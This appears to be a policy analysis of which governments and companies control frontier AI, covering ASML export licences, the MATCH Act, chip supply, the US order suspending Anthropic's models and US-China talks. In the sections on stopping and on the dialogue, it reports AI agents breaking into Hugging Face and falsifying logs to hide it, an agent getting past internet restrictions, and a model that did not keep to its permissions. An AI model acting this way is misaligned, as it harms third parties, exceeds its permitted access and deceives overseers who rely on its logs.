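ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export many of its machines, and the history of those licences shows how freely the government has been able to decide. The details below come from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) and tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

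| Year | What the United States did | What the Netherlands did |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Pressed the Dutch to stop EUV sales to China | Blocked the first sale at the last minute |
| 2023 | Restricted two more DUV models itself, because they contain some American parts | Had just begun to require licences for the more advanced DUV machines |
| 2024 | Updated its rules | Took over the licensing of those two models and copied the American wording on lithography |
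| 2026 | Congress considered the MATCH Act, which would force allies to go further | Lobbied against the bill and formally rejected it |

Each time the Dutch tightened their export rules, they moved towards the American position. In 2023, when the Dutch rules were still looser than Washington wanted, it imposed its own limits on the chipmaking machines on the grounds that they contained American parts. The Dutch minister who took over the licensing in 2024 said she did so for her country's security, and she may well have meant it, but the Netherlands was choosing to administer a restriction that the United States had already imposed.

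The Netherlands still had some freedom to restrict sales of DUV machines to China. If it had stopped them all in 2019, China would probably have far less computing power today. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of these machines between 2024 and early 2026, and Huawei's AI chips are made with machines of this type. American rules left room for many of those sales, so the Dutch were not defying Washington by allowing them.

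The MATCH Act would remove most of this freedom. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the United States could apply its own law to foreign machines that contain American technology.

The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China, which may matter more than stopping new sales. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce more and more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. Critics of the bill say Chinese engineers might learn to repair and copy the machines.

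The Dutch object partly because ASML could lose revenue. China provided a third of the company's revenue in 2025, and ASML's finance chief says a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%. The Dutch also want to make the decision themselves. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* that the Netherlands wants to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, but that this "must happen on a voluntary basis".

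China can put pressure on the Dutch too. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML could have to break Chinese law to comply with it.

In theory, the Dutch could use their position against America by refusing to license exports of ASML's machines to TSMC or to factories in the United States, and they wouldn't need American consent to do so. But this would ruin ASML's business and anger the country that the Netherlands relies on for its defence, and no Dutch government has shown any interest in it. So the Netherlands can restrict sales to China with American approval and can bargain over how strict to be, but it has not shown that it can sell China anything that Washington is determined to stop.

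### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan could do more damage to American AI than any other country on this list, because TSMC makes most of the leading chips. If Taiwan stopped exporting them, American companies would soon be unable to expand their data centres at anything like the present pace. But Taiwan relies on America for weapons and on American customers for much of TSMC's income, so a threat to stop would be hard to believe. A Chinese blockade, which Taiwan wouldn't control, is a more plausible reason for the exports to stop.

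TSMC also matters to China. Huawei used a proxy to obtain three million chip dies from TSMC, and these were worth more to Huawei than years of its own early production. Stricter checks by TSMC or the Taiwanese government could have prevented this, so Taiwan has some influence over how well American export controls work.

South Korea is in a similar position with high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies want badly. But the United States, not South Korea, cut off sales to China, with a ban that covered Korean memory. South Korea also makes more AI models than the other chip-making countries, but none of them is at the frontier.

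Japan makes important chipmaking machines and materials, and the MATCH Act would give it the same 150 days as the Netherlands. Japanese developers rely partly on foreign models. Rakuten, for example, built on DeepSeek's V3.

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have much more influence if they acted together. The United States could probably punish any one of them, but it couldn't do without Dutch lithography, Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Japanese equipment all at once. Together they could demand a say in export controls, or even in how American companies test their models. They haven't done so, and it would be hard to arrange because they compete with each other, sell to different customers and depend on American protection to different degrees.

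### The Gulf states

The Gulf states have money and room for large data centres. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and several American companies, including OpenAI, announced a campus in Abu Dhabi designed to use 5 gigawatts. That is about a tenth of the power shortage Morgan Stanley expects in America by 2028. Connecting a new power station to the American grid can take years, so Gulf sites could help American companies grow faster than they could at home.

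But the chips in these data centres are American, and exporting them requires a US licence, so Washington can limit how much the Gulf states build and whom they serve. A Gulf government could slow a project by withdrawing its money or land, but the company would then look for another investor or site. Gulf money would matter more if other investors lost confidence in AI.

The table gives a rough judgement on each country or group of countries as of early December 2026.

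| | Build a frontier model | Delay or stop others | Change how developers test and release models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Only with Google's chips, money and agreement | Hardly at all | Yes, by persuasion, while Washington allows AISI early access |
| European Union | No | It can keep models off its market but can't stop research elsewhere | Yes, by law, though it has barely used its new powers |
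| France | No, but Mistral gives it a start | Hardly at all | Mainly through the EU |
| Netherlands | No | Yes against China, with American support | Mainly through the EU |
| Taiwan | No | Yes in theory, at ruinous cost to itself | Very little |
| South Korea | No, though it makes several notable models | Partly, through memory, but America already sets the limits on sales to China | Very little |
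| Japan | No | Partly, through chipmaking equipment | A little, through its own testing institute |
| Gulf states | No | They could slow some projects by withholding money or sites | Very little |

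## Whether companies or governments decide

Most of what other countries can do about frontier AI needs Washington's approval, but inside both America and China, companies choose what to train. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own laboratories, although the White House can stop a chip from leaving the country. Chinese companies also choose what to train, although China looks more centralised from abroad and people often assume that its companies build what the government tells them to. The Chinese government has more control over chips and public releases. The American government interferes less often, but in June 2026 it forced a company to switch off its best models three days after their launch.

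### What to train

No American law requires developers to ask permission before training a model. The closest requirement was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Six months later, xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch speculatively estimates was trained with five times as many operations as the reporting threshold.

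Chinese developers don't need permission to train models either. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services for the Chinese public and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, could also ignore investors for years because his hedge fund funded the company.

State investment usually gives officials a small say in AI companies. In March 2025, according to Reuters, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu joined funding rounds for Zhipu worth about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million). In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. The stake and board seat probably help the government control what ByteDance's apps show people, but there is no sign that they determine which models ByteDance trains.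 China's national AI fund is smaller than Alibaba's capital spending between April and June 2026.

### Which chips to use

American developers can use any chips they can afford. Google designs its own and OpenAI rents Nvidia's. The US government limits what Nvidia sells abroad, but it doesn't tell American companies which chips to buy at home.

Washington decides which chips Nvidia may sell to Chinese companies, and Beijing decides whether those companies may buy them. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Beijing was still holding back purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips in November 2026. In an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary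 Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought the country was "probably many years behind".

These decisions slow Chinese developers down. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that pre-training a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. Both figures rely on a guess about how much data Moonshot used, which it hasn't disclosed, but the ratio between them doesn't depend on that guess.

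DeepSeek's choice of chips shows how far Beijing's authority goes. According to the Financial Times' *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025), officials encouraged the company to try training R2 on Huawei's chips, but it went back to Nvidia's when that failed. Liang reportedly told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham thinks that ratio is fair for running models. For training, he estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is eight to ten times as fast as Huawei's chips, so the 16,000 would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

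Chinese companies also got around the shortage in ways the Chinese government didn't block, such as buying graphics cards and renting chips abroad. The US government closed most of the rental market.

### What to release

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

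The US government ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under its export-control powers, the same kind it uses to keep chips from China. Its letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company called the order disproportionate. It's hard to judge whether the government overreacted, because we have only Anthropic's account of the evidence.

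Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for trusted organisations that defend computer networks, while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Moon (2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

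In return, Anthropic had to block the technique that had worried the government and promise to look for security risks and report malicious use. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026).

The US government can order a model off the market within hours, without a new law. But it did this after Fable's launch, even though Anthropic had already spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with US officials and Britain's AISI. In a system that worked well, those tests would have found the problem. An export rule could also restrict research within an AI company. If the order had lasted, Anthropic's foreign researchers would have been unable to use the company's best models in their own work.

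The US government later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. But OpenAI seems to have decided for itself not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably keep to what it had permission to do.

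The day after that report, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have some force, because a company that broke it would risk angering a government that had switched off Anthropic's models three months earlier.

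China's system is more predictable. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the public. A technical standard from February 2024 gives an idea of what the assessment requires. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard's first category of unacceptable content is content that violates "core socialist values".

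Baidu had to keep its Ernie chatbot in limited testing for more than five months before opening it to everyone on August 31, 2023. Chinese companies have since released new models quickly, so approval doesn't seem to delay them much now. The approval tests concentrate on what a model says and weren't designed to find out whether it can hack into a bank, which is closer to what worried the American government about Fable.

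### When to stop

The clearest cases of a frontier developer stopping its own work come from OpenAI. In July 2026, nearly 700 of its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

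On September 20 an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two leading models on Epoch's index, so the pause didn't keep the company from the frontier for long.

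OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again. No American government has ever halted a training run, and it isn't clear that existing law would allow it to, though Congress could pass a law that does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but Trump rejects anything that would "control or stifle" the technology (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

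The Chinese government could stop a company much more easily. In November 2020 regulators cancelled the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before it was due to raise at least $34 billion. There seems to be no public case of Beijing stopping a frontier training run, or of a Chinese developer pausing one because of an accident like OpenAI's. Chinese companies may have had fewer such accidents because their models are weaker, or they may not have disclosed them. Washington has probably done more than Beijing to slow Chinese training, if chip shortages count.

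### What Beijing wants from AI

The Chinese government has enough power over its companies to order them to concentrate on transformative AI. Whether it wants to is one of the more important disagreements among people who study it.

China's official texts on AI are mostly about using it. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China's AI development should be "application-oriented". That August, the State Council's AI Plus policy set targets for how widely people should use AI agents and devices. In October, in its recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026, the party's Central Committee called on China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

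Some of the same texts can be read as more ambitious. The State Council wrote that AI Plus should bring about "a revolutionary leap in productivity" and change how people live and work. That is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which is based on AI's effects on the world. The first of the policy's six areas is science, where the government wants AI to speed up major discoveries. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should "attach importance to the development of general artificial intelligence", and the draft 2026 plan mentions several routes to it. But the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which would describe any modern chatbot, so these phrases don't show that the leadership expects a machine that can do everything a person can.

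Several company founders have been much clearer. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, translated by ChinaTalk, Liang said "our destination is AGI". He explained that building on Meta's Llama made sense for a company that only wanted to make applications, but DeepSeek had to study new designs. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and said the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself.

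The government may share these aims but prefer not to say so. Announcing a race to superintelligence would give Washington a reason to tighten the chip controls. On this reading, AI Plus creates customers whose spending funds the research, and the drive for domestic chips prepares China for a long contest.

The other reading is that Chinese leaders see AI the way they see electric cars or high-speed rail, as an important industry that should make the economy more productive. On this reading, Liang can pursue AGI as long as his models are also useful to Chinese factories and hospitals.

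Beijing's actions on chips are better evidence than its written statements, and they favour the second reading, at least for this decade. A government that expected the decisive period to be 2027 or 2028 would be unlikely to leave a huge shipment of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. It might do so if it expected that period in the mid-2030s, because by then a domestic chip industry would be worth more than one large delivery from Nvidia. The refusal is therefore evidence that Chinese leaders aren't in a hurry, but it doesn't show that they have no interest in transformative AI.

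Government officials could also change their minds quickly. Few American officials worried about models' hacking ability in 2024, but two years later the Commerce Department was shutting down a model.

### Slowing down with a rival close behind

Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that AI companies should slow, or "pace", their progress so that safety work can keep up. But in a passage that Qian quotes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over China. He therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible.

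A simple formula shows what this allows. Suppose America starts six months ahead, China keeps up its present pace, and America slows to a fraction of its own:

months of slowdown = (lead − smallest acceptable lead) ÷ (1 − American pace as a fraction of normal)

| Smallest lead America will accept | If it stops completely | If it goes at half speed | If it goes at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
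| None | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These times are probably too short, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If Chinese developers slowed to three-quarters of their normal pace when American developers slowed to half, the United States could keep up the slowdown for 24 months instead of 12 before using up its lead.

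Qian's objection is about the smallest acceptable lead. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that America should first tighten export controls and block distillation, so that it would be more comfortable slowing down later. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by their policies, she thinks the real answer is "the larger, the better". If so, the smallest acceptable lead rises whenever the actual lead does, and America is always in the bottom row of the table.

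She thinks the reason is psychological. When measurements show that China is behind, people worry instead about something else that might let it catch up, such as its electricity or its returning scientists. She considers most of these worries unfounded. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Even if more researchers returned to China, they couldn't change much during a slowdown of a few months.

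Amodei's arithmetic is sound, but he hasn't said how large a lead would be enough, and without a number his argument can justify waiting forever. But Qian's argument is weaker if AI is about to greatly speed up AI research, because a few months could then matter much more in 2028 than they do now, and a larger lead would make sense.

OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that a company can slow down despite rivalry. It held back its largest run in August, just weeks after Kimi K3 brought China within about four and a half months of the frontier. But it did so because its agents had attacked another company, and the pause lasted only weeks. Nobody has tried a pause long enough to use up most of the lead, or one that began before anything had gone wrong.

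The size of the gap also affects whether the two governments will talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him "more leeway" to allow discussions with China (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Chris McGuire, the former White House official who supports the chip controls, thinks a close race makes talks harder because China still believes it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). China would have little reason to accept an agreement that slowed both sides equally, since that would keep it in second place.

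### The US-China dialogue

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold formal talks on AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led the first exchange in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the discussions "candid, in-depth and constructive", wording officials usually use when talks have produced little they can announce.

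Xi visited Washington a few days later. The two sides then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

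Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, days after the new American rule on renting chips. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, though its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the rule earlier that week. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. That would be broader than Xi and Biden's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the new agreement isn't in any written statement.

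The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It isn't clear whether the round took place or produced anything. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, wants them to also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

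Even the incident channel still needs a lot of work. The governments haven't published a definition of an incident or said who will answer the calls. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology, points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. They would also need technical staff to run the channel.

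The attack on Hugging Face shows why reporting matters. OpenAI's agents carried it out between July 11 and July 13, and according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company worked out on July 20 that they were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might have spent a week trying to decide whether the United States was behind the attack. The American government couldn't have explained what had happened, because OpenAI didn't yet know its agents were involved.
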